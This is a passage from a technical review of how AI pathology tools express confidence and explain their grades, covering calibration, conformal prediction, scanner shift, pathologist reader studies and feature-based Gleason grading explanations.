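A raw score of 2.2 gives a confidence of 0.9 when T is 1 and 0.8 when T is 1.6, so setting T to 1.6 would fix the overconfident bin above. Developers choose T using labelled cases kept out of training. Changing T doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUC stays the same.

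Calibration also depends on how common the disease is. If a model is well calibrated on a test set in which half the regions are cancer, a region it scores at 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 of being cancer. In a laboratory where only 10% of regions are cancer, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so a region with the same appearance has only a 50% chance of being cancer. Innani and colleagues include calibration in the evidence needed to defend the use of a Gleason grading tool. A laboratory would have to check calibration on its own mix of patients.

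### Ambiguous tissue and unfamiliar tissue

Plass and colleagues distinguish reducible (epistemic) uncertainty from irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty. Uncertainty is reducible when the tissue is unfamiliar to the model, such as a rare small-cell cancer of the prostate that was missing from its training slides. More examples would help in that case. Uncertainty is irreducible when the tissue itself is ambiguous. For example, expert pathologists disagree about glands on the border between Gleason patterns 3 and 4, and training on more of them will not resolve the ambiguity.

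The sensible response to low model confidence depends on its cause. An ambiguous gland may call for a second opinion on a close grading decision, but if the tissue is unfamiliar to the model, the pathologist should ignore the tool and assess the tissue from scratch.

A class probability is a poor guide to unfamiliar tissue. The softmax has to divide a total of 1 among the classes the model knows, so a model trained only on benign prostate and ordinary prostate cancer could give a lymphoma a benign probability of 0.99. Several models together can do better. Imagine two regions and the cancer probabilities from four separately trained models:

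| Region | Four models | Average | Uncertainty within models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline glands | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 0.00 bits |
| Unfamiliar tissue | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

The last two columns use entropy, which for a probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The entropy of the average is 1 bit for both regions, but for different reasons. All four models give probabilities near 0.5 for the borderline glands, whereas for the unfamiliar tissue each model's prediction is fairly confident but the predictions conflict. An interface that displayed only the average would make the two regions look the same. The method can still miss errors, because models trained on the same slides can agree on a wrong answer for tissue that was not in those slides.

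Nearest neighbours offer another check. Software can measure the distance between the features of a new tile and those of every training tile. A common trust score compares two of these distances:

trust score = distance to the nearest tile of any other class ÷ distance to the nearest tile of the predicted class

If the model predicts pattern 4 for a tile, and the closest pattern 4 tile is 2 units away while the closest tile of any other class is 6 units away, the score is 6 divided by 2, or 3. A score near 1 means the tile is about as close to another class as to the predicted one. Despite its name, the score does not measure the pathologist's trust.

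The ratio is better at detecting ambiguity than unfamiliarity. A tile unlike anything in the training set, 40 units from pattern 4 and 120 units from everything else, also scores 3. A tool meant to catch such tiles has to use the distance itself. But features from pathology encoders still carry traces of the scanner, according to *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026), so ordinary tissue could look distant merely because a different machine scanned it.

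### From tiles to a slide

The confidence for a region and the confidence for its slide can differ widely because a slide has so many regions. A model with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per tile will, on average, wrongly flag ten tiles on a benign slide of 10,000. If the errors were independent, the chance of it flagging none would be 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. A rule that called a slide cancerous whenever at least one tile was positive would therefore misclassify almost every benign slide. To keep false alarms to 5% of benign slides, the false-positive rate per tile would have to fall to about five in a million.

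A bright spot alone is therefore weak evidence of tumour. Suppose a laboratory reads 100 such slides, 10 of which contain a small metastasis covering 20 tiles, and the model finds 90% of tumour tiles. It will mark 180 tumour tiles and about 1,000 benign ones, so only about 15% of the bright tiles will contain tumour.

A cluster of bright tiles is stronger evidence than a single one, but it is hard to calculate how much stronger because errors on the same slide are not independent. One group of unusual histiocytes may produce dozens of adjacent false positives. Most benign slides might then have no false positives, while a few have a large, convincing patch of them.

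Wong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPath*, show that software can reinforce its own errors when it counts such repeats as new evidence. They studied AI agents that move across a slide and use a language model to describe one view after another. On slides from 30 cancer types, two earlier agents diagnosed lung adenocarcinoma in 50% and 54% of slides, although it was the correct diagnosis for only 5%. In one example, the language model repeatedly misread ovarian cancer as lung cancer, and each repetition strengthened the wrong answer.

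If every view favours lung over ovarian cancer by 3 to 1, five independent views give 3⁵ = 243 to 1, or 99.6% for lung. If all five contain the same misreading, they provide only as much evidence as one view, which is 3 to 1, or 75%. One version of BayesPath averages the evidence over the views instead of multiplying it, so similar views count at most once, and its confidence was better calibrated than with multiplication. The system's average accuracy over five tasks was only 58.6%, far too low for diagnosis, but counting the same evidence more than once can affect any slide-level confidence that adds up evidence from tiles.

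### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. The user chooses a tolerable error rate, and the method makes the sets large enough to contain the correct answer at the corresponding rate. With 99 labelled cases kept out of training and an error rate of 10%, it works as follows:

1. For each of the 99 calibration cases, calculate a nonconformity score, usually 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class.
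2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. The general rule for the rank is (n + 1) × (1 − error rate), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9.
3. For a new case, calculate the score of every possible class and keep each class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.70, so a class needs a probability of at least 0.30 to be included in the set. A biopsy with a probability of 0.85 for grade group 2 gets the set {2}. A biopsy with 0.55 for grade group 2 and 0.35 for grade group 3 gets {2, 3}. If no class reaches 0.30, the set is empty.

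The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the score of its correct class is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks in the combined list, so it has a 90% probability of falling within the first 90. *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (2025) expresses the same rule as a p-value for each class, calculated as (k + 1) / (n + 1), where k is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one and n is the number of calibration cases. A class stays in the set if its p-value exceeds the error rate. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are uncalibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

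However, the guarantee is only an average. A hypothetical sample of 1,000 regions might contain 800 easy ones and 200 at the blurred edge of a tumour. If the sets contain the right label for 780 of the easy regions and 120 of the edge regions, coverage is 90% overall but only 60% at the edge. A pathologist examining the edge can't apply the 90% figure to those regions. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also warns that average coverage does not imply coverage for a subgroup.

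Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, but a laboratory has only one. With ten calibration cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, and the chance that true coverage is below 85% is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. In a test on histology images, *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) found that 19% of small calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. Coverage clustered closer to the target as the sets grew.

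### Prostate biopsies from Stockholm

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) reported an early large test of conformal prediction in pathology. They used biopsies from a screening trial in Stockholm and calibrated each class separately so that the error rate would hold for each one. They flagged a biopsy for human review when its set of predicted labels was empty or contained more than one label.

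| Task | Method | Wrong | Flagged | Correct single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer or benign, 794 biopsies | AI alone | 14 | – | 780 |
| | Conformal, 99.9% | 1 | 175 | 618 |
| Grade group, 354 cancers | AI alone | 117 | – | 237 |
| | Conformal, 67% | 98 | 82 | 174 |
| | Conformal, 80% | 62 | 160 | 132 |
| Cancer or benign, 179 rare tissues | AI alone | 44 | – | 135 |
| | Conformal, 99.9% | 3 | 143 | 33 |

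For cancer detection, errors fell from 14 to 1, but 22% of the biopsies went to a pathologist without an answer from the model. Whether this improves the overall result depends on how well the pathologist reads those biopsies. Grading was harder, and at the 80% confidence level the model gave the correct grade as a single answer for only 8 of the 62 biopsies in grade group 2.

The 99.9% figure is somewhat generous for a calibration set of 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers. Under the p-value rule above, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 calibration cases in each class. Olsson and colleagues describe a rule without the extra 1, which allows single answers with fewer cases, but a calibration set of this size supports a guarantee of roughly 99.7% to 99.8%. The observed error rate of 1 in 794 is compatible with either guarantee.

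The rare tissues included unusual cancers and benign conditions that mimic cancer. The method flagged 80% of them and avoided most of the errors. It was also indiscriminate, giving no benign mimic a correct single answer even though the AI alone had correctly classified 20 of the 21 cases of basal cell hyperplasia. Every flagged case received the set {benign, cancer}, and none received an empty set. With two classes, the method amounts to setting two cut-offs on the cancer probability and flagging the cases between them. Both ambiguous and unfamiliar tissue can fall in that range, so the pathologist learns that the answer is unreliable but not why.

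Sets of grades may also represent expert disagreement better than a single grade does. On 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded, the sets covered 65% of the specialists' individual votes at the 67% level and 83% at the 80% level. Sets with more than one grade typically contained two.

Later researchers have extended the approach to other cancers and to foundation models, the large general-purpose encoders that now underlie many pathology tools. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) applied it to whole slides of lung cancer. In *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026), the sets reached their target coverage on every dataset, including histopathology, and more accurate models tended to produce smaller sets. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) adds a measure called the rescue rate, which is how often the set contains the correct class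 when the top answer is wrong. Sets that list nearly every class will also have a high rescue rate, so the rate should be read alongside the average set size.

### New scanners and stains

All these guarantees assume that new slides resemble the calibration slides. Olsson and colleagues tested this assumption with 449 slides scanned on two machines. When they trained the model on images from one scanner and tested it on images from the other, the error rate exceeded every limit they chose. The tissue was identical, so only the scanner could explain the failure.

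The same failure can be used to detect a change in scanner or laboratory. The team estimated that comparing the distribution of predictions with that of the calibration set could reveal the new scanner after 49 slides, and a combined change of laboratory and scanner after 10 or 12. This would help a laboratory decide whether to recalibrate a tool, but it does not protect patients whose slides are analyzed before the change is detected.

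Accuracy figures can miss shifts in a model's confidence between scanners. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 foundation models on 384 breast slides, each scanned on five machines. The AUC stayed largely stable across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. A fixed cut-off such as 0.5 then gives different sensitivities on different scanners, even though the model ranks the slides equally well on each.

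Calibration can worsen drastically when images come from a new source. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested 15 encoders on images of blood cells, which are simpler than tissue but raise the same technical issue. The average ECE rose from 0.004 on the original source to 0.35 on three new ones. Temperature scaling fitted at the original source lowered it only to 0.32, because the models were already well calibrated there. Scaling with labelled images from the new source lowered it to 0.07. A vendor's calibration certificate is therefore weak evidence of calibration at a hospital with another scanner, and the hospital would need labelled cases of its own.

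Developers cannot assume that a calibration method that works well on familiar data will also work well on new data. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods for medical models that combine images and text, and found that the ranking on familiar data was a weak guide to the ranking on new data. Better robustness does not guarantee better calibration either. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), training seven pathology models to ignore stain and scanner generally improved their classifications but increased calibration error in four of them.

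A cut-off can perform differently on new cases even within one hospital. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a model called BRAVE and proposed using its low scores to exclude breast biopsies from routine review. They chose a cut-off below which the hospital's earlier data contained no malignant cases, then applied it unchanged to new biopsies. Of the new cases below the cut-off, 4.7% were malignant. BRAVE ran in the background and did not influence anyone's care. Small numbers of cases may partly explain the result. For frozen sections, which pathologists read during an operation, the team's cut-off excluded 68 cases in the internal data without a miss, which is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4%.

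### Reading with a confidence display

Xu and colleagues also ran a reader study with eight pathologists, four of whom had less than five years' experience. The pathologists judged 100 breast biopsies and 100 frozen sections for malignancy, and 39 surgical specimens for whether chemotherapy had eliminated the tumour. Each pathologist read every case twice in a randomised crossover design with a four-week washout, once with the slides alone and once with the slides plus BRAVE's predicted category, the probability of that category and a heatmap.

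Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 0.885 to 0.951. Mean reading time fell by 15.8%, from 158 to 133 seconds. The paper reports 18.8% because it divides the time saved by the shorter time. The reduction was about 17% in the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for task, experience and study period, although the order of the reads also affected reading time. Balanced accuracy rose most for the less experienced pathologists, from 0.830 to 0.930, while their senior colleagues improved from 0.940 to 0.971.

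These gains cannot be attributed to the confidence display, because the study had no arm in which pathologists saw only the prediction. They might have done just as well with a label such as "malignant". It is also unclear what the heatmap shows, since it is called a "confidence heatmap" in one part of the paper and an "explanatory heatmap" in another.

The results for each task make the limitation clearer:

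| Task | Pathologists alone | BRAVE alone | Pathologists with BRAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 0.884 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| Frozen sections | 0.900 | 0.955 | 0.959 |
| Response to chemotherapy | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.918 |

BRAVE made no errors on the biopsies, so a pathologist who always followed it would have scored higher than the assisted group did, and a confidence value could not have helped anyone reject wrong advice. On the third task, pathologists with BRAVE did better than BRAVE or pathologists alone. They must have accepted some correct answers and overruled some wrong ones, but the study does not show whether the probability, the heatmap or their own reading of the slide guided them. The sample was balanced between the classes, so the probabilities may not have the same meaning in a clinic where malignant cases are less common.

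No published experiment appears to have changed only the confidence display while pathologists read the same slides with the same AI answers. Confidence values are still a popular proposal, and *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends them as a safeguard for young pathologists.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), the closest study to this topic, varied the confidence score of a breast cancer decision-support AI that was right about 80% of the time. When the score was low, participants agreed with the AI less often and took longer. A high score did not significantly increase agreement, but it came with a small drop in diagnostic performance, which the paper attributes to possible over-reliance. Extra caution is useful only if the AI tends to be wrong more often when its score is low, so the benefit of showing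 scores depends on their calibration.

The effect may also be slight. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who could see the AI's certainty rated their own confidence at 7.82 on average when the AI was confident and 7.69 when it was uncertain. When they could not see it, the averages for the same two groups of images were 7.54 and 7.47. The gap therefore grew from 0.07 to 0.13, but the AI's certainty was introduced together with explanations, so even this small change may not be due to the confidence value.

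## What pathologists ask for, and explanations in their own terms

To learn which explanations and confidence cues would help pathologists, researchers have interviewed them and watched them work with prototypes. The two methods sometimes give different results, because pathologists ask for features they later ignore and find uses nobody planned.

### What pathologists want to know first

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. Before using the tool, the pathologists wanted to know its strengths and limits, what its developers had designed it to do well, and how it tended to grade, not only the reasons for individual predictions. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

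A tool's grading tendencies matter because competent pathologists disagree about where Gleason pattern 3 ends and pattern 4 begins. If a tool was trained on grades from specialists who readily call poorly formed glands pattern 4, a pathologist who knows this can give less weight to its pattern 4 calls on borderline glands and more weight to its pattern 3 calls. A heatmap of the gland would not show her this tendency.

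Most of these requests don't require an explanation method. A developer could answer them in a few printed pages covering who labelled the training slides, which tissues the tool handles badly, and whether it tends to err high or low. A pathologist would want to know, for example, that the AI in Olsson and colleagues' test often misclassified rare tissues.

More recent evidence about what pathologists want is limited. *Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology* (Rajpoot, Haworth and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed roundtable in June 2025 about AI that drafts reports on drug-safety studies. The participants regarded traceability as essential. The paper proposes that each section of a draft should show which data, literature and decision rules it relies on, and that the AI should provide confidence scores and alerts for unusual findings. However, the roundtable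 was not a survey. It was hosted by Histofy, which employs some of the paper's authors, and the participants worked on drug safety rather than patient diagnosis. Evans and colleagues and Manz and colleagues came closer to hospital practice by asking pathologists to judge particular types of explanation.

### Boxes, maps and labels in a lymph node tool

In *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists*, Hongyan Gu and colleagues observed eight pathologists at one US medical centre, who had 1 to 43 years of experience. The pathologists looked for breast cancer metastases on 16 lymph node slides, using the research tool Impetus for 12 and a plain viewer for four.

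Impetus marked the largest clusters of unusual-looking tissue with two yellow boxes. Its "attention map" coloured each tile by how unusual it looked and, after the first round, also by how uncertain the model was. Despite its name, this map did not show the attention weights of a slide-level model. A separate prediction map showed the probability of tumour. Pathologists could also label regions to retrain the model as they worked.

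In almost every trial, the pathologists started by zooming in on the boxes. They had little use for the attention map, which two of them described as redundant. A box marks a place to check first, whereas a reader has to pan, zoom and interpret the colours of a map before knowing what to do.

The researchers expected pathologists to use the prediction map to judge the model and decide where it needed more labels. Instead, the pathologists studied the tissue in a box for a few seconds, switched to the map, and took a lack of colour as confirmation that the tissue was benign. This is risky, because a deposit the model has missed also has no colour. Impetus had trouble finding small deposits, which were the ones pathologists most wanted help with.

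All eight pathologists said they understood that the boxes marked visual outliers, but this general explanation did little to help when a particular box looked wrong. One pathologist called the choice "a little bit random", and another noticed that Impetus was picking out fat and started to guess why. The researchers suggest letting the user click on a box to compare it with tissue that Impetus had not selected. They would show this comparison only on request, since the boxes are meant to save time. Pathologists also asked whether they could assume that the tissue outside the boxes was normal. They could not, because Impetus displayed only two clusters at a time.

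The pathologists' behaviour differed most clearly from what they said when it came to labelling. All of them said they understood the idea, and one said she would add labels if she knew they improved the model. But they put nearly all their labels on the recommended boxes, and only one looked for other regions to label. When the prediction map was wrong, the pathologists tended to diagnose the slide by eye rather than correct the AI.

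They also quickly confirmed macrometastases the AI found but re-examined slides it marked as negative. A pathologist can check a positive answer at one spot but has to search the whole slide to check a negative one. The researchers therefore suggest that a tool should display its five most suspicious regions even when it finds no tumour. The pathologists in Browning and colleagues' survey valued the AI's negative answers, but their tool was a finished commercial product, whereas Impetus was retraining during the session and nobody had measured its accuracy.

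### A grade with its evidence attached

The same group's next tool, *xPath* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2020), put more emphasis on evidence. The group first interviewed four experienced neuropathologists, who wanted to see the evidence behind a proposed grade and be able to overrule it, much as they check a trainee's work. It then built xPath to grade meningioma, the most common primary brain tumour in adults.

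The World Health Organization's rules for grading meningioma are unusually explicit. A tumour is grade III if it has at least 20 mitoses in ten adjacent high-power microscope fields, and grade II if it has 4 to 19. It is also grade II if it invades the brain or has any three of five features, including necrosis (dead tissue) and prominent nucleoli. Some subtypes also raise the grade, but xPath leaves those to the pathologist. Its models assess eight criteria and combine them using the published rules.

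The screen shows the proposed grade above the list of criteria, with an arrow pointing to the criterion that determined it. Clicking on the mitotic count opens a list of the cells that the AI counted. Each cell has a probability, a confidence level and a Grad-CAM++ heatmap, and clicking on it opens its location on the slide. The pathologist can approve a cell, reject it or mark it as uncertain, and the software updates the grade. If the AI counts 21 mitoses and the pathologist rejects two, the count falls to 19 and the grade drops from III to II. One participant added five mitoses to the existing 19, which raised the grade to III.

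Pathologists can therefore fully inspect how the criteria lead to a grade, but assessing those criteria from tissue still depends mostly on neural networks, which make mistakes. The mitosis model had an F1 score of 0.755, where 1 would mean no missed or false detections.

Twelve pathologists, eight of them residents, from three medical centres tried xPath remotely. Each graded one case with a plain viewer and one to four others with xPath.

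| Measure | Plain viewer | xPath |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grades | 7 of 12 | 17 of 20 |
| Average time per case | 5 min 56 s | 7 min 13 s |
| Rated help with workload (1–7) | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Rated wish to use it in future (1–7) | 3.8 | 6.4 |

The accuracy result is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.12, even treating every reading as independent, and the study used only six test cases. The plain viewer had no AI, so the study cannot separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of receiving a proposed grade.

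The pathologists rated xPath as needing significantly less effort than the plain viewer, although they spent 77 seconds longer on each case with it. They took longer because they carried out their usual search and then clicked through the AI's findings. The published average effort rating for xPath, 0.91, is wrong, because the stated scale runs from 1 to 7. All 12 pathologists preferred xPath to the plain viewer.

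All three wrong grades with xPath were too low, and Gu and colleagues attribute them to over-reliance. The pathologists spent most of their time on the listed evidence and missed features that the AI had not found. An evidence list makes false detections easy to reject but cannot show what the AI missed. Participants said they would rather have too many candidates than too few, since rejecting one takes only a moment. The group's later tool, NaviPath, focuses on guiding pathologists around the slide.

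The 12 pathologists had mixed opinions of the heatmaps. Two found them hard to interpret, especially when the highlights were scattered across the image. In other failures, the heatmap had a single bright spot in the wrong place. The team blames the training labels, which recorded whether a small image contained a mitosis but not where. Another participant could usually tell which cell the heatmap indicated, and one worked out from the heatmaps that the AI had probably counted neutrophils, a type of immune cell, as mitoses. The researchers suggest that future tools should also identify the property that made a cell look like a mitosis, such as a jagged outline.

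### Similar past cases

Pathologists often compare a difficult slide with reference images or earlier cases. Hegde and colleagues' tool SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours) automates the search. According to the Impetus paper, it converts a selected patch of tissue into a list of numbers and returns the images in its database whose numbers are closest. The pathologist can then see what similar-looking earlier patches turned out to be.

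Two images can be similar in many ways, so a search that starts from fused prostate glands might return tissue with the same stain and density of nuclei instead of other fused glands. Cai and colleagues therefore built a version that lets pathologists refine the results by choosing part of the patch, picking good examples from the results, or asking for more of a named concept.

The retrieved cases explain an AI's answer only if the AI used them to reach it. Suppose a tool finds the ten nearest patches in its database, seven of which are labelled pattern 4, and proposes pattern 4 by majority vote. The ten patches are then the basis for the answer, and a pathologist who thinks four of the seven are mislabelled has good reason to reject it. If a separate classifier proposes the grade and the software adds similar images afterwards, those images only illustrate the answer. They could look convincing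 even if the classifier had relied on something else.

The same applies to prototypes, which Plass and colleagues note can be real training images or artificial ones. Both kinds can help a newcomer to the tool by showing what a class generally looks like, but they don't show why the tool assigned a particular gland to that class.

Image search also takes time. Gu and colleagues cite a study by Tschandl and colleagues in which users took significantly longer with search tools than with tools that proposed a diagnosis. Similar cases may be most useful for rare or puzzling findings, where a pathologist would look for comparisons anyway. A separate reader study tested PathSearch, a newer retrieval system.

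### GleasonXAI: grading by named features

Another approach is to train the model on the words that pathologists use. Mittmann and colleagues did this with GleasonXAI, which colours prostate tissue by named features instead of only by Gleason pattern. The features for pattern 3 are individual and compressed glands. Those for pattern 4 are cribriform, glomeruloid, and poorly formed or fused glands, and those for pattern 5 are cords, solid groups, single cells and comedonecrosis (dead tissue in the centre of a tumour nest).

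An international group of 54 pathologists, with a median of 15 years' experience, examined images of 1,015 tissue cores, small discs that are easier to annotate than whole slides. For each core, three pathologists received outlines of the areas that earlier graders had assigned to a Gleason pattern, and chose the features that explained the pattern. They could disagree with the pattern, but this procedure makes features and patterns agree more than they might have if the pathologists had described the tissue without seeing a grade.

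The pathologists shared a vocabulary but did not always apply it in the same way. At least two of the three agreed on the Gleason pattern for 97.5% of tissue pixels, but on the feature for only 86.4%. Agreement fell to 67.8% when the team used more detailed descriptions, so more specific explanations are more open to dispute. For the four features with the least agreement, which included single cells and comedonecrosis, about nine in ten annotated pixels were marked by only one pathologist.

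When pathologists disagree, models are usually trained on the majority vote, which discards minority opinions and nearly erases the rare features. GleasonXAI uses soft labels instead. If two pathologists call a pixel cribriform and one calls it poorly formed, the training target is 0.67 cribriform and 0.33 poorly formed. In one comparison of models trained on the features, soft labels raised the Dice score for the resulting Gleason patterns, with each class weighted equally, from 0.168 to 0.625.

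The Dice score measures the overlap between the model's regions and the annotated ones:

Dice = 2 × shared area ÷ (model's area + annotated area)

On the ordinary version of the score, GleasonXAI averaged 0.713 for Gleason patterns and a network trained directly on the patterns averaged 0.691, each over three training runs. The difference is small, but it suggests that predicting named features first did not make the pattern maps worse.

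This result measures only segmentation, meaning how well the model reproduces the regions the annotators marked. No pathologist graded cases with GleasonXAI, so nobody knows whether the feature names improve decisions or merely make the output more agreeable.

GleasonXAI never ranked comedonecrosis, single cells or glomeruloid glands as the most likely feature, although it gave them some probability. Comedonecrosis is important for judging a patient's risk. The model usually confused these features with others in the same Gleason pattern, so the pattern could be right while the stated reason was wrong. Applying the model to whole slides also needs more work, particularly for pattern 5.

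### Correct words, wrong grounds

An explanation in familiar terms can be unsound, because a model can recognise a feature correctly and still base its grade on something else. For example, a network might have separate outputs for features and patterns. If tissue with cribriform glands happened to have a bluer stain in the hospital that supplied the training slides, the feature output could learn to recognise the glands while the pattern output learned to recognise the tint.

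| Slide | Tissue | Stain | Feature shown | Pattern proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | Cribriform | Blue | Cribriform | 4 |
| New hospital | Cribriform | Normal | Cribriform | 3 |
| New hospital | Well-formed glands | Blue | Well-formed glands | 4 |

The feature is correct in every row but never determines the pattern. At the training hospital, the explanation would look perfect. A pathologist would notice the problem only on a new slide where the glands and the tint didn't appear together. Plass and colleagues warn of a related misuse, in which someone wins unjustified trust by attributing an AI's decision to an acceptable feature that played no part in it.

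GleasonXAI avoids this particular failure because it has no separate pattern output. It obtains the probability of each pattern by adding up the probabilities of that pattern's features:

P(pattern 4) = P(cribriform) + P(poorly formed or fused) + P(glomeruloid)

The tint can affect the pattern only by changing the feature probabilities, as long as the pattern depends on nothing else and the rule for combining them is fixed. It also helps that the team trained the network on the feature labels, so training did not reward it for encoding extra information about the grade in the probabilities. If a developer added a direct route from the image to the grade to gain some accuracy, the tint could affect the grade without changing the probabilities.

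The display also has to show enough of the calculation. Suppose the model gives a region probabilities of 0.40 for individual glands, 0.35 for cribriform glands and 0.25 for poorly formed glands. Individual glands are the most likely feature and belong to pattern 3, but the two pattern 4 features add up to 0.60. A screen that showed only the top feature and the top pattern would pair "individual glands" with pattern 4, which would look like a contradiction.

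Even with this design, the model might recognise cribriform glands by their tint. The sum guarantees that the pattern follows from the named features, but not that the network detected them from relevant cues. Named features still help in practice, because a pathologist can look at the tissue and see whether the glands are cribriform. With only a grade or a heatmap, she would have to guess what to check.

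### Removing the named features

*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, November 2026) measures how much a grade depends on its named evidence. The system uses a pathology foundation model to describe each small square of tissue with 1,536 numbers. A sparse autoencoder then converts these numbers into 2,048 features, of which only about 48 are active at a time. Features that are rarely active are often easier to match with something recognisable.

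The team used the GleasonXAI annotations to name 69 of these features after six kinds of tissue structure. Adding up the features for cribriform glands, for example, gives a map of where those glands appear. Measured against the pathologists' annotations, the maps ranged from very good to mediocre, with an AUC of 0.949 for cords, 0.899 for cribriform glands, 0.759 for poorly formed and fused glands, and 0.719 for comedonecrosis.

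Unlike GleasonXAI, the grading network uses all 2,048 features, including the 1,979 without names. It could therefore base a grade on unnamed features while the screen showed a convincing cribriform map. To test this, the researchers set the named features for one pattern to zero, ran the grading network again and counted how many of its calls for that pattern disappeared. Setting any features to zero might disrupt the network, so they also did this with 20 random sets of unnamed features, each matched to the named set in number and activity. The figures below come from 100 test slides.

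| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in calls | Change with random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The grading network clearly relies on the named features, almost completely for pattern 3 but less so for pattern 4. On the full test set of 506 slides, the network still made 51% of its pattern 4 calls with every feature named for cribriform, poorly formed or fused glands removed. Glomeruloid glands may explain some of these calls, since they also belong to pattern 4 but were too rare to be given their own features. The rest could reflect real structures that nobody has named or some irrelevant property of the slides.

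Removing the features for well-formed glands also raised the number of pattern 4 calls by 52%. The absence of these glands apparently pushes the network toward a higher grade, so a map of cribriform glands shows only part of what determines the grade.

The removal test can be run on a single slide. In one region, removing the cribriform features lowered the probability of pattern 4 by 0.61, which is strong evidence that they mattered there. Software could also use the test to warn a pathologist when removal barely changes a call, because the named maps do not account for that call. Zafeiriou and colleagues propose offering pathologists both the maps and the removal test, but leave a reader study to future work.

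### Counterfactual images

Names can describe only what the vocabulary covers, but a counterfactual image shows how the tissue would have to change for the model to give a different answer. If a model calls a region pattern 4, for example, the software might redraw it with more solid growth until the model calls it pattern 5. The pathologist can compare the two images and judge whether the difference should matter. This is close to the interface that Plass and colleagues recommend, which lets experts ask "what if" questions.

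Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, another paper from November, extended such images from single tiles to whole slides. The method has four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, trained on 141 million tiles from 32 types of cancer, provides a library of visual concepts. The software picks one that is associated with the desired answer.
2. It selects the tiles with the most attention in the model under study and shifts their features towards the concept.
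3. An image generator draws new tissue from the altered features, working in overlapping windows so that neighbouring tiles join smoothly.
4. The original model analyses the edited slide, which shows whether its answer has changed.

The researchers tested nine changes of answer on 134 slides. The amount of editing needed varied greatly. For colon tissue, the probability of cancer approached 1 after edits to about 6% of the tiles. In a prostate model's change from pattern 4 to pattern 5, the probability of pattern 5 passed 90% after edits to about 1% of the tiles. In head and neck cancer, a change from HPV-negative to HPV-positive required edits to half the tiles before the probability of HPV-positive passed 50%, and it reached only about 70% when every tile had been edited.

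A small area of pattern 5 can legitimately change a Gleason score, so a model's strong response to 1% of the tiles is not necessarily a fault. If the model's answer flipped when the colour changed but the glands did not, that would suggest it relied on the stain.

Choosing tiles by attention worked at least as well as choosing them at random for all nine changes. This suggests that attention is a reasonable guide to where an edit will have an effect, although it does not make the attention map a faithful explanation. Step 4 checks the result directly.

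Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, with two pathologists assessing each case, without knowing which method had produced each image. In 55 of the 60 assessments, the pathologist rated the SCALE image as more plausible than images from two simpler versions of the method. In 58, the pathologist thought the edited image matched the intended diagnosis better than the original did.

Both tests set a fairly low bar. The first compared artificial images only with other artificial images, some of which had visible seams or distortions. In the second, an image only had to look more like the target than tissue of a different class. The pathologists did not use the images to diagnose anything or to decide whether the model was right, so the review shows that the edits were recognisable but not that they help with diagnosis.

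A realistic counterfactual can also mislead, because the generator may alter the glands, nuclei and colour at once, and the pathologist will probably attribute the new answer to whichever change she notices first. To find out which change caused it, researchers would have to make each one separately, for instance by altering the colour while leaving the glands intact. Qin and colleagues cannot yet do this for individual structures, because SCALE edits whole tiles rather than single glands or cells.

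## AI assistance in Gleason grading

Several groups have tested AI assistance in Gleason grading using simpler tools than Mittmann and colleagues' GleasonXAI. Pathologists who use such tools tend to agree more closely with experts and with one another, but it is harder to show that their grades become more accurate.

### Fourteen readers and coloured glands

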